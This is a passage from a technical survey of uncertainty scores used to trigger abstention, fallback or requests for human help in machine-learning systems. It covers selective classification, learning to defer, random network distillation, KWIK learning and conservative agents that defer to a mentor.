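| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

Mutual information did worst at abstaining on CoverType but best here. It is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' own predictions. Entropy is the log loss a forecaster should expect if the stated probabilities are right. In bits, it is 1 for a fair coin and 0.29 for an event with 95% probability. Mutual information therefore measures how much one would learn, on average, from one label about which member is right.

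Two inputs show how this differs from the zero-one measure. The first two columns give the probability that each of two members assigns to class 1.

| Member A | Member B | Zero-one epistemic | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.17 bits |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.007 bits |

In the first row, the members choose the same class but differ widely in confidence, so mutual information is high and the zero-one measure is zero. In the second row, their probabilities barely differ but fall on opposite sides of one half, so mutual information is low and the zero-one measure is high. An unfamiliar image often resembles a known class enough that every member chooses it, with varying confidence. The zero-one measure then gives that image the same score as one on which all the members are sure, so no threshold on that measure can separate the two.

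The size of the gap depends on how the system approximates the distribution over its weights. With a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights of the last layer, the zero-one measure reached 0.808 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.845 for mutual information.

Detection performance depends even more on which unfamiliar data is used. In another test, with a classifier trained on ImageNet and Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information scored 0.969 on house numbers but 0.711 on ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because they fool such classifiers. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows that this dependence is unavoidable. The best possible detection score for an input is a likelihood ratio, which divides how common the input is among the unfamiliar data by how common it is among the familiar data. The best score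 therefore changes with the unfamiliar data, which the designer of a deployed system rarely knows in advance. The ratio also contains no loss function, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs could still miss the familiar ones that the model gets wrong.

### Choosing examples to label

The active learning test used handwritten digits, photographs of clothing and four sets of small medical images, with small networks and Monte Carlo dropout. On the digits, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier started by training a network on 100 labelled images. In each of 50 rounds, they added labels for the 100 images with the highest epistemic uncertainty and retrained the network. They tracked its error rate as the labels accumulated.

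The zero-one measure did best on this task, although it was the worst of the three at detection. The proposed explanation is that a label is most useful where plausible models disagree about the answer itself. In the first row of the last table, a label would change the network's confidence but not its answer, whereas in the second row it could settle which class to choose.

This explanation fits a network that must always answer, which is how the test judged the networks, but it may not carry over to one that can abstain. When a network can abstain, finding out which member is right can be useful even if both favour the same class, as the safe-stop example showed, yet the zero-one measure gives such inputs the lowest priority. None of the three tests measured how much the chosen labels help a system with a fallback. The active learning test also left out total uncertainty, so it shows which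 version of epistemic uncertainty worked best but not whether epistemic uncertainty beats total uncertainty.

### Predicting numbers instead of classes

Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for regression models in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*. They used ensembles in which each member predicted a mean and a spread. They derived total, aleatoric and epistemic measures from four loss functions and tested these measures on the same three tasks.

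Total uncertainty was best for abstention under every loss function. With log loss, it scored 0.323, against 0.397 for epistemic uncertainty (lower is better). With squared error, the two were nearly equal, at 0.320 and 0.325, so the choice between them does not always matter in practice.

For the detection task, the networks learned to read a four-digit number from a mosaic of handwritten digits and then received other kinds of images. The ranking of the measures reversed on this task. Under log loss, epistemic uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.827 and total uncertainty had 0.802. Aleatoric uncertainty, in its simplest form, had 0.713.

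The active learning results show a similar pattern but are much noisier. Fishkov and colleagues ranked all the measures on each data set and averaged the ranks. Under log loss, the average rank was 13.9 for epistemic uncertainty, 15.7 for total uncertainty and 20.5 for random choice, but the ranks varied by one to three places between runs.

One loss function, the quadratic score, seems to give a far more dramatic reversal, but there is reason to distrust it. Its total measure was among the best for abstention but had an average rank of 29.2 for active learning, well behind random choice. One of its epistemic measures was among the worst for abstention but had the best active learning rank of all, 12.6. One of the aleatoric measures simply rises with the predicted spread under all four loss functions, so it orders inputs identically and should have about the same active learning rank under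 each. Its rank was between 16.7 and 18.0 under three of them but 30.3 under the quadratic score, so something other than the ordering of inputs must have affected the quadratic results.

### Larger models and repeated human labels

Most of these experiments used small images or small tabular datasets. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran the abstention and detection tests on ImageNet with a larger network. They compared methods of estimating uncertainty, using total uncertainty for abstention and epistemic uncertainty for detection.

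A single ordinary network was highly competitive at abstention, though some methods beat it. Ensembles and several other methods clearly outperformed it at detection. An engineer concerned only with errors on familiar inputs may therefore gain little from training an ensemble of five networks. Evidential networks, which learn to output a distribution over probabilities in a single pass, did worse than the ordinary network at abstention and were among the worst methods at detection.

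These tests all assess epistemic uncertainty indirectly, because a normal data set has one label per input, not the true probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues used data sets in which many people had labelled each image, and treated the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. They could then calculate the model's regret (its excess loss over an ideal predictor) on each image, and compare 14 methods by how well their epistemic estimates identified high-regret images.

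The resulting ranking was largely unlike those from detection and active learning, and some methods near the top on one task were near the bottom on another. Each task's ranking stayed stable across training runs with different random starts, so the differences between tasks are unlikely to be noise. However, human disagreement about a blurred photograph is only a stand-in for chance.

Paplhám and colleagues also prove which trigger score gives the highest coverage when the selective risk and the average regret on accepted inputs must both stay below set limits. The optimal score is (1 − *λ*) × aleatoric + *λ* × epistemic uncertainty, with *λ* between ½ and 1. At *λ* = ½ it ranks inputs by total uncertainty, and at *λ* = 1 by epistemic uncertainty alone. This result holds for the true uncertainties, but a model has only estimates of them.

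### From exploration bonus to penalty

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, researchers have used the score from random network distillation for both purposes by reversing its sign. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method to make agents explore.

The method uses a target network, whose random weights never change, to turn each observation into a list of numbers. A predictor network trains on the agent's observations to reproduce those numbers. Its error is low on observations like those it has often trained on and high on new ones, so the error measures novelty. The agent receives this error as a bonus on top of the ordinary reward.

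Because the target's output is not random, an agent cannot keep earning the bonus by watching noise, as it could if it were predicting what happens next. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, agents pursuing only the bonus found more than half of the rooms on the first level. The best agent, which also received the game's rewards, often found 22 of the 24 rooms.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try out new actions. It estimates the value of each action partly from the value of the best action available next, and its estimates for actions missing from the record can be far too high. The agent then prefers those actions, with no new experience to correct it. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, proposed subtracting the exploration bonus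 instead of adding it, which discourages the agent from choosing unfamiliar actions.

They had to change where the bonus enters the calculation, subtracting it from the estimated value of the next action rather than from the recorded rewards. The recorded actions are familiar, so their bonus is close to zero and subtracting it would do almost nothing. The agent chooses the next action itself, and that action may be unfamiliar.

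Random network distillation performed poorly in this role. For a simulated two-legged walker, Rezaeifar and colleagues found that the predictor's error differed little between recorded actions and random, shuffled or slightly altered ones. They judged the method "not discriminative enough" and instead used the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input.

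#### A penalty that the agent can follow

In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) repeated that comparison and found, unlike the earlier paper, that random network distillation separated recorded actions from altered ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 networks. The only discrepancy they found in the earlier code was that the predictor had two fewer layers than the target, which may have made it too small to learn the recorded data. They could not confirm that this caused the different result because the earlier paper did not list its settings.

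However, good separation did not produce a good agent. To find out why, Nikulin and colleagues removed the value estimates and trained an agent almost entirely to minimise the penalty. The agent should have learned to copy the recorded actions, but its penalty stayed well above the penalty for those actions.

The problem was the conditioning, or how the target network combines the state of the world with the action. The simplest method joins the two into one list of inputs, but in a small two-dimensional example, the penalty's slope pointed towards the recorded action only when the agent was already close to it. With feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), the network processes the action and uses the state to rescale and shift the result. This made the slope lead to the recorded action from anywhere.

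With FiLM, the agent averaged 85.2 on a set of simulated movement tasks, where 100 is roughly expert performance. The best earlier method without an ensemble averaged 73.6, and the best with an ensemble averaged 85.7. A penalty used during training therefore also has to guide the agent back, whereas a deployed trigger only has to put inputs on the correct side of a threshold.

#### Counting with many random targets

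*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) identifies two further faults. Before training, the error is higher for some inputs than for others only because of the random weights. After long training, the error no longer distinguishes inputs seen often from those seen only a few times.

Their version uses many fixed random targets. Each time an input occurs, the predictor trains towards the output of one target picked at random. After *n* occurrences, its best output is the average of the *n* outputs picked. The expected squared distance between that average and the mean of all the targets is the targets' variance divided by *n*, so the predictor's output provides an estimate of 1/*n* without keeping a count. The final score combines this estimate with the predictor's distance from the mean of the targets, because that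 distance is more reliable for rarely seen inputs.

Yang and colleagues added the score to the reward to encourage exploration, which led to higher final scores than the original method in three hard video games. For offline learning, they subtracted the score from the reward. Their method then averaged 86.0 on the movement tasks and 76.0 on a set of maze tasks, compared with 82.6 and 60.9 for the method of Nikulin and colleagues. But Yang and colleagues took those last two figures from a third paper. Nikulin and colleagues had reported 85.2 and 76.6, which would leave almost no gain on movement and none on mazes.

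Reversing the sign can work here because the penalty is meant to prevent harm that comes from ignorance. The agent overrates actions missing from the record, which are the same actions an explorer would want to try. But like the Jensen–Shannon score in the fog, this novelty score does not account for chance, so a system that used it alone to trigger fallback would go ahead with a familiar action that often fails.

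The penalty also falls between exploration and fallback. It makes the agent cautious only through what the agent learns during training. Once the agent is running, the method doesn't compare an uncertainty score with a threshold or provide a fallback, so the agent still acts in unfamiliar situations.

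## Estimators trained to decide when to fall back

A penalty of that kind applies only during training, but triggering fallback requires a score after training. That score only needs to separate outputs the system should act on from outputs it should not, so likely errors should score as more uncertain than likely successes. The score must be computed for every input before the system acts, often for a model that engineers cannot retrain.

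A fallback score should stay high on noisy inputs, no matter how many of them the model has trained on. An exploration score must instead shrink as data arrive, as does epistemic uncertainty, which Gillis and Trappenberg note vanishes with unlimited data.

### The risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at each level of coverage when a system answers its most certain inputs first. Suppose a model answers ten inputs and gets three wrong:

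| Top probability | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk in ideal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.94 | wrong | 30% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.90 | right | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.86 | right | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.80 | right | 60% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.71 | right | 70% | 14% | 0% |
| 0.64 | wrong | 80% | 25% | 13% |
| 0.58 | right | 90% | 22% | 22% |
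| 0.51 | wrong | 100% | 30% | 30% |

With a threshold of 0.70, the system answers seven inputs and gets one wrong, a selective risk of 14%. Raising the threshold to 0.92 leaves three answers, including the wrong one, so the risk rises to 33%. A stricter threshold can make the remaining answers less reliable if the model is confident about some of its errors.

The ideal order puts all seven right answers first. For a model with accuracy *a*, this order gives a selective risk of zero up to a coverage of *a*, and 1 − *a*/*c* at any higher coverage *c*. The difference between the last two columns averages 0.12. This average gap is the risk that a perfect ranking would have avoided, but it still depends on the model's error rate. A model that makes no errors has a gap of zero however badly it ranks its inputs, so the gap compares rankings most clearly when the models have similar accuracy.

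A curve computed over all inputs can hide what happens to some of them. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that abstention can widen existing accuracy gaps between groups.

### What separates real classifiers from ideal ones

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser's 2025 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, traces the gap between the real and ideal curves to five causes. Some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier gets some of them wrong. The model may be too simple to match that classifier, and its score may rank inputs in the wrong order. A small test set makes the measured curve inexact. The fifth cause combines incomplete training with differences between training and deployment data.

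In experiments on photographs, larger networks came closer to the ideal curve, and networks were further from it on images whose labels people disagreed about. These results are more dependable than the thesis's theorem, which states that, with unlimited test data, the gap cannot exceed the sum of the first three terms. A classifier that always answers "1" on inputs where that is right 40% of the time is a counterexample. At 40% coverage its gap is 0.6, but by the thesis's own formulas the ambiguity term is 0.4 and the other two are zero. The five causes are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a way to calculate exactly how much each adds to the gap.

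The thesis also explains why better calibrated probabilities may not improve a trigger. Squaring every probability in the table above would change the threshold needed for 70% coverage, but the same seven inputs would pass. Any adjustment that preserves the order leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. Rabanser tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes:

| Network | Measure | Top probability | After temperature scaling | Ensemble of five |
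|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Calibration error | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| | Average gap | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | Calibration error | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| | Average gap | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Calibration error | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| | Average gap | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.026 |

Temperature scaling removed 94% of the small network's calibration error but almost none of its gap. Rabanser attributes the ensemble's smaller gap to averaging five networks' predictions, which changes the ranking of the inputs, though a lower error rate could also explain part of the difference.

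Temperature scaling can also change how inputs rank by certainty when there are more than two classes, though usually only slightly. Suppose a network's raw outputs are 10, 9 and 0 for one image and 10, 8.2 and 8.2 for another. Their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.75. Dividing the raw outputs by 2 changes the top probabilities to 0.62 and 0.55, so the first image now ranks as more certain.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, a later version of the same analysis, accept that such changes can bring small improvements but reverse some of the thesis's advice. The thesis recommended certain forms of binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy of a group of similar scores, and vector scaling, which adjusts the raw numbers class by class. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning because it gives many inputs the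 same score, making the choice among them effectively random. They also cite tests in which histogram binning and vector scaling both made the ranking worse.

### Scores read off the finished model

The simplest trigger scores use the probabilities that a classifier already produces. Besides the top probability, engineers use the margin between the two largest probabilities, and the entropy of the whole list. With two classes, all three give the same order. With more, they can disagree:

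| Probabilities | Top probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.23 bits |
| 0.48, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 1.52 bits |

The first input is more certain by top probability and entropy, and the second is more certain by margin. If every error has the same loss, top probability is the natural choice because it ranks inputs by expected loss.

These scores need no extra training and almost no computing time, and they work with a frozen model that exposes its probabilities. However, they need held-out data to set the threshold. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) chose a threshold that gave 75% coverage on a network's training images, but coverage on new images was only 64% because the network was more confident about images it had been trained on.

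The scores fail when the model is confidently wrong, and changes to training can make such errors more common. One such change is label smoothing, which moves a little of each training label's probability from the right class to the others. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) identifies it as a cause of worse abstention.

More computation does not always produce a better ranking. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's tests on CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout with 100 passes per image was no better than the top probability from a single pass. Rabanser instead proposes using the copies of a network that engineers save during training. The system abstains if many of these copies disagree with the final network's answer. This needs only one training run, but each saved copy has to process the input.

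On CIFAR-10, the average gap was 0.019 for the top probability, 0.009 for the saved copies and 0.007 for an ensemble of five. On traffic signs, however, the gap was 0.011 for the saved copies and 0.001 for the top probability. The method's advantage therefore has to be checked for each task.

### Error predictors and distances

An engineer can also train a second model to predict whether the first one is right. The second model can use the first model's internal features, which contain information missing from the final probabilities. It needs labelled examples that the first model did not train on. A classifier that gets 99.9% of its 50,000 training images right leaves only 50 errors to learn from, and they may not resemble the errors it makes on new images.

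An error predictor can also test how well the classifier's existing confidence score ranks its predictions. Rabanser and Papernot show that little ranking error remains if no second model can identify mistakes better than that score does. If a second model does better, the difference shows how much the ranking could improve. But an error predictor learns only from the errors in its data, so it may also be wrong about kinds of input missing from those errors.

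Distance scores measure how far an input lies from the training data, in either the original measurements or the features inside a network. They need no errors or labels. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe related methods that estimate how common similar inputs were in training and reject the rare ones. Other methods reject inputs that an autoencoder reconstructs badly.

The version that needs the least computation stores only the average of the training data, called the centroid, and calculates one distance per input. It can be misleading when the data form separate clusters. If half the training images show night scenes and half show bright daylight, their average looks like dusk, so a dusk image would get the lowest possible score even though the training data contain none. Like any detector of unfamiliar inputs, a distance score also misses errors the model makes on familiar ones.

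### Training the classifier and selector together

The designs so far add a score to a model that was trained to answer everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv argue that a model meant to answer only some inputs should be trained for those inputs. They compare this to an exam with ten topics in which students answer five questions of their choice. A student who prepares only the five easiest topics should do better than one who studies all ten.

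Their network, SelectiveNet, has a shared body and three output layers, or heads. The prediction head gives an answer, and the selection head gives a number *g* between 0 and 1. In use, the system answers if *g* is above a threshold. During training, *g* acts as a weight on each example's loss *ℓ*:

- selective risk *r* = Σ *gᵢℓᵢ* / Σ *gᵢ*
- coverage *φ* = the average of *gᵢ*
- selective loss = *r* + *λ* × max(0, *c* − *φ*)²

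Here *c* is the target coverage. Without the last term, the network could reduce its loss by selecting only a few very easy examples. Geifman and El-Yaniv set *λ* to 32, so a coverage of 0.6 when the target is 0.7 adds a penalty of 0.32.

The third head makes an ordinary prediction for every example, and its loss counts for half of the total, so the shared body keeps learning from all the data. Without this head, the network would concentrate on a subset of the examples before it had developed useful features, and would tend to overfit the wrong ones. Engineers discard the head after training.

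On CIFAR-10, all the methods had an error rate of 6.79% at full coverage. At 80% coverage, SelectiveNet's error rate was 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for an ordinary network that fell back when its top probability was low. At 70% coverage, the error rates were 0.32% and 0.42%. SelectiveNet did not hit its coverage targets exactly. A network trained for 75% coverage answered 80% of new images until Geifman and El-Yaniv reset its threshold using held-out images, which did not need labels.

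Salem, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks*, pointed out that this design can give an example a fractional weight, such as 0.6, in training, although in use the system must either answer or abstain. Their version randomly selects or rejects each example during training, selecting it with probability *g*, and uses a smooth approximation of that choice to calculate how to update the network's weights. For photographs in 100 classes, accuracy at 90% coverage rose from 88.7% to 89.8%, but at 60% coverage it did not improve. The gain was larger when predicting Californian house prices, where the average error at 50% coverage fell from $37,800 to $32,200.

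Much of SelectiveNet's benefit, though, seems to come from training the classifier on a chosen subset rather than from the selection head itself. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) reports earlier findings that SelectiveNet does better when the top probability of its prediction head replaces the selection head's score. Rabanser made this replacement in his tests, and SelectiveNet still had a smaller average gap than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, 0.015 against 0.019. The SYNC method instead uses the top probability to guide the selection head during training, and on one data set its selection head beat SelectiveNet even when SelectiveNet used the top probability.

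Joint training needs the full labelled training set and control over the model, so it cannot be used with a frozen model. Changing the target coverage may also require training a new network, since each network is trained to answer a particular share of inputs. In Rabanser's CIFAR-10 test, an ensemble had a gap of 0.007, smaller than SelectiveNet's, and an ensemble can be used at any coverage.

### Learning to defer

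All these designs estimate only the model's errors, but the value of handing a case to a person also depends on that person's errors. Learning to defer trains one system on both the model's errors and the person's.

A classifier with *n* classes gets one extra output, "defer". If it answers, its loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If it defers, its loss is *c*. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the simplest form of *c* as 1 when the expert is wrong and 0 when the expert is right. A more general form multiplies the expert's error by a constant and adds a penalty for consulting the expert.

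Training cannot minimise this loss directly, because it jumps between values and gives no indication of which small change would improve the network. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed a smooth substitute in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). For one expert, the form given in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) is

*L* = *ℓ*(*y*) + (1 − *c*) × *ℓ*(defer),

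where *y* is the right class and *ℓ*(*k*) can be minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to output *k*. The first term raises the probability of the right class. The second raises the probability of deferring on examples that the expert got right.

To see why this works, suppose that an input has a 0.6 probability of belonging to one class and 0.4 of belonging to the other, and that the expert is right 80% of the time on such inputs. The loss is lowest when the outputs for the two classes and "defer" are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.8, which gives probabilities of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44. "Defer" is the largest, so the system asks the expert. If the expert were right only half the time, the probabilities would be 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, and the system would answer. In both cases it makes the choice that is more likely to be correct.

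This property, called consistency, assumes that the network can represent any function, which real networks cannot do. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that several of these losses also don't guarantee that training will find a perfect combination of answering and deferring whenever the network can represent one. The 2024 paper on consistent losses proposes alternatives that have both properties.

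Joint training also lets the classifier specialise in cases that the expert handles badly. The main obstacle is data, because each training example needs both the right label and the expert's answer. Ruggieri and Pugnana note that expert answers usually exist for only a small sample. Estimates of the expert's accuracy also become inaccurate when staff change or when a tired expert makes more mistakes than the records show. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses part of this problem by allowing the set of experts to vary.

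### Three computer systems

Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues (2026) found in *When Machine Learning Isn’t Sure* that the time available for a decision can rule out most of these designs. They added uncertainty triggers to three models that help design or run computer systems.

| | Server design | Cluster management | Storage requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Minutes | Milliseconds | Microseconds |
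| Preferred score | Spread of a Bayesian network's predictions | Width of a conformal prediction interval | Distance from the training data |
| Fallback | Simulator or engineer | Simple scaling rule | Send request to two drives |

The server model predicts how much memory bandwidth a planned server will use. Gohil and colleagues trained six ordinary models on 1.2 million measurements from four types of Google server. Their average errors were 6.6% to 8.5% on these familiar types, but 56% to 94% on a fifth type called Amber. A Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight, had a slightly higher error of 8.7% on the familiar types. Its advantage was that the spread of its predictions rose from 1.2 gigabytes per second on the familiar types to 15.6 on Amber, where its error was 47.7%.

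The network did not flag every new server. When it trained on only two types, it had errors of 12.8% and 11.8% on two unseen but similar ones, with spreads of 1.9 and 3.4. Engineers can set a threshold for the spread, in gigabytes per second, according to the error they can tolerate. If the spread exceeds it, they drop the proposed design or run a simulator that takes hours. The network processes each input repeatedly until the spread settles, which takes less than a minute. This study shows that the spread can separate one very different server from similar ones, but with so few server types it provides little evidence that the spread can rank smaller errors. The server with the 3.4 spread had a slightly lower percentage error than the one with 1.9.

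For cluster management, Gohil and colleagues used Sinan, an existing model that allocates processors to a web application every second and predicts whether an allocation will make responses too slow. On a test application, the share of responses that exceeded the time limit rose from 5% at 200 users to over 22% at 450, because Sinan's training data covered no more than 150 users.

They treated Sinan as a fixed model and added conformal prediction, a method that builds an interval around a prediction from the model's errors on a calibration set. They used 3,850 calibration examples and gave more weight to those most like the current input. If the interval was wider than 15% of the prediction, the system fell back to a rule that adjusts processor allocation by 10% or 30% according to how busy the processors are. The rule ran at the same time as Sinan, so falling back caused no delay.

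Gohil and colleagues report that this cut violations by 2–11%, apparently in percentage points, with similar processor use. Replacing Sinan with a Bayesian network cut violations by 4–16%, but took 760 megabytes of memory and broke the requirement to leave the model unchanged. A more cautious scaling rule with no learned model had the fewest violations, but allocated up to three times as much processor capacity.

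The storage model, Heimdall, predicts whether a solid-state drive will be slow to handle a request, and redirects the request if so. A typical request takes about 100 microseconds. A Bayesian network needed 238 microseconds to assess each request, and conformal prediction needed about 500 with 1,000 calibration examples. With 100 examples, conformal prediction was faster but classed 99.84% of requests as uncertain. Computing the distance from the centroid took 7 microseconds.

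When the distance exceeded that of 90% of the training examples, the system sent the request to two drives and used whichever answered first. With straight-line distance, the system sent 5.2% of requests to both drives. Average delay fell by 12%, and the delay that only one request in 1,000 exceeds fell by 56%. With Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much each measurement normally varies, the two delays fell by 18% and 57%, but the system sent 17.3% of requests to both drives. Gohil and colleagues prefer the straight-line version because it gives nearly the same protection against long delays with much less duplicated work.

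These gains come from the trigger and the fallback together. Sending a request to two drives helps whenever the first is slow, so some of the improvement might remain if the system duplicated a random 5% of requests. Gohil and colleagues compared their design with duplicating every request, but not with duplicating a random 5%. That comparison would show how much the distance score itself contributes.

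They also suggest using the scores to decide when to retrain a model and which examples to include, but they did not test this. Using the scores this way would be exploration, and a score that includes noise is a poor guide for exploration.

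## Asking for help as both fallback and learning

When a system is too uncertain about an input, it can ask a person instead of acting on its own prediction. It can also keep the person's answer as a training label, which may help with later inputs. Ideally, the system asks for help less often as it learns.

### Knowing what it knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined a strict form of such learning, called KWIK. For each input, the learner must either predict the output to within a stated accuracy *ε* or reply "I don't know", in which case it sees the answer. A run fails if any prediction is inaccurate, and the probability of failure must be at most *δ*. The number of "I don't know" replies must also stay within a fixed bound. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs, so later inputs need not resemble earlier ones.

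The simplest KWIK method works by elimination. The learner keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit every answer so far. If they all predict the same output, it gives that output. Otherwise, it requests the correct output and removes every hypothesis that predicted something else.

Suppose a household robot is tidying up and knows that its user wants exactly one of four kinds of object left in place: medicines, papers, keys or glasses. The right answer is glasses.

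| Object | Hypotheses left | Predictions | Robot's response | User's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Medicines, papers, keys, glasses | 1 leave, 3 move | Asks | Move |
| Mug | Papers, keys, glasses | 3 move | Moves it | |
| Papers | Papers, keys, glasses | 1 leave, 2 move | Asks | Move |
| Keys | Keys, glasses | 1 leave, 1 move | Asks | Move |
| Glasses | Glasses | 1 leave | Leaves them | |

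The robot asks three times and makes no errors. It can never need a fourth question, because every question removes at least one hypothesis and a correct answer never removes the true one. In general, *N* hypotheses require at most *N* − 1 questions. If the glasses had come first, one question would have been enough. The robot could move the mug before it knew which hypothesis was true, because all of them agreed about mugs.

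When outputs are random, the learner has to predict their probability. For a biased coin, Li and colleagues' method asks for help 1/(2*ε*²) ln(2/*δ*) times, which is 738 times if *ε* and *δ* are both 0.05. After that it stops asking, even if the probability is one half and the next outcome is pure chance. A KWIK learner says "I don't know" only while it is still learning the probability, so that response is not a sufficient fallback trigger where errors have serious consequences.

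### From exploration to alignment

Li and colleagues developed KWIK to describe what several efficient exploration methods in reinforcement learning had in common. One of these, Rmax, tracks which situations an agent has learned accurately and encourages it to visit the others.

Their example is an agent choosing among three routes. The cost of each stretch of road is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent does not know the weights. It first takes the middle route, which costs 13. An ordinary regression can fit that trip perfectly and predict a cost of 14 for the other two routes, so the agent would keep taking the middle route even though the top route costs 12. A KWIK learner instead works out which costs it can calculate from the stretches it has already travelled. It cannot calculate the cost of one stretch on the top route, so the agent provisionally assumes that this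 cost is zero and tries the route. On every trip, the agent either takes the best route or learns a cost that it could not have calculated. With *d* features, it therefore takes a worse route at most *d* times.

In this use, uncertainty directs the agent towards what is unfamiliar. In 2016, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, proposed that the same signal should make a system stop and ask a person. The paper sought ways to recognise when training data don't determine the right classification, a problem called inductive ambiguity identification.

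Taylor and colleagues tell a parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The training photographs showed all the Soviet tanks in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Tank type and brightness explained the training data equally well. A KWIK learner with both hypotheses would have asked for a label when it first saw an American tank in sunshine. They were interested in KWIK because it can rule out critical errors altogether, and they considered 95% accuracy insufficient where a single error could be highly undesirable.

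### When no hypothesis is right

The learner must start with both hypotheses. If every member of an ensemble had learned brightness, they would all agree and no request for help would be triggered. The tidying robot would fail in a similar way if its user wanted both the medicines and the glasses left alone. If the robot came to the medicines first, the answer "leave" would rule out the other three hypotheses, and the robot would then move the glasses without asking. KWIK guarantees accuracy only if the truth is among the hypotheses, and Li and colleagues left the other case as an open problem. Taylor and colleagues note that a later version tolerates some departures from this assumption, but may need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of variables, even for linear functions.

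A larger set of hypotheses is more likely to include the true one, but learning from it can require far more questions. One example is the set of rules of the form "yes only if certain features are all present", with *n* possible features. A learner that may guess "no" when unsure makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner, which must ask when unsure, may have to ask on the order of 2^(*n*/2) questions. With 40 features, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, and the second may have to ask roughly a million questions. Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK methods only for simple cases, such as small finite sets of hypotheses and linear functions of a few variables.

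*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that some classifier on the learner's list is always right. As in KWIK, the learner sees a label only when it abstains, but the classifiers on its list may also abstain on inputs they cannot handle. The learner is compared with the classifier that abstains least often among those that make no mistakes.

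The learner eliminates any classifier it sees make a mistake. If the remaining classifiers all respond the same way, it copies them. If they differ, it abstains with a small probability so that it can see the label, and otherwise gives one of their answers. If it abstained at every disagreement, it might never stop, because the label eliminates no classifiers when some answer correctly and the rest abstain.

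Over *T* inputs, this method can limit mistakes to about *T*^*μ* and extra abstentions to about *T*^(1−*μ*), for any *μ* between 0 and 1. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a better combination of growth rates. Ignoring constant factors, a designer expecting a million inputs could choose 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 extra abstentions, or 100 mistakes and 10,000 extra abstentions. Without KWIK's assumption, a method must accept some mistakes unless it asks at every disagreement.

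### Planning for the worst plausible world

An agent that acts over time has a further problem, since one bad action may do permanent damage. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent for this setting. It starts with a list, possibly infinite, of world-models that predict observations and rewards, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level *β*, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case reward across those models.

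Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can let a mentor choose the next action. It has two triggers for doing so:

- **To learn:** the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result beats its own worst-case value by a random margin. This is based on Thompson sampling, the exploration method described earlier.
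- **To stay safe:** the agent always defers if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove a safety result about events that have never happened before. If such an event can be recognised within a set limit on computation, the list contains a model that matches the true world except that all reward stops once the event occurs. Until then, no observation can distinguish this model from the true world. If *β* is high enough, the agent keeps taking the model into account, so any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or defers.

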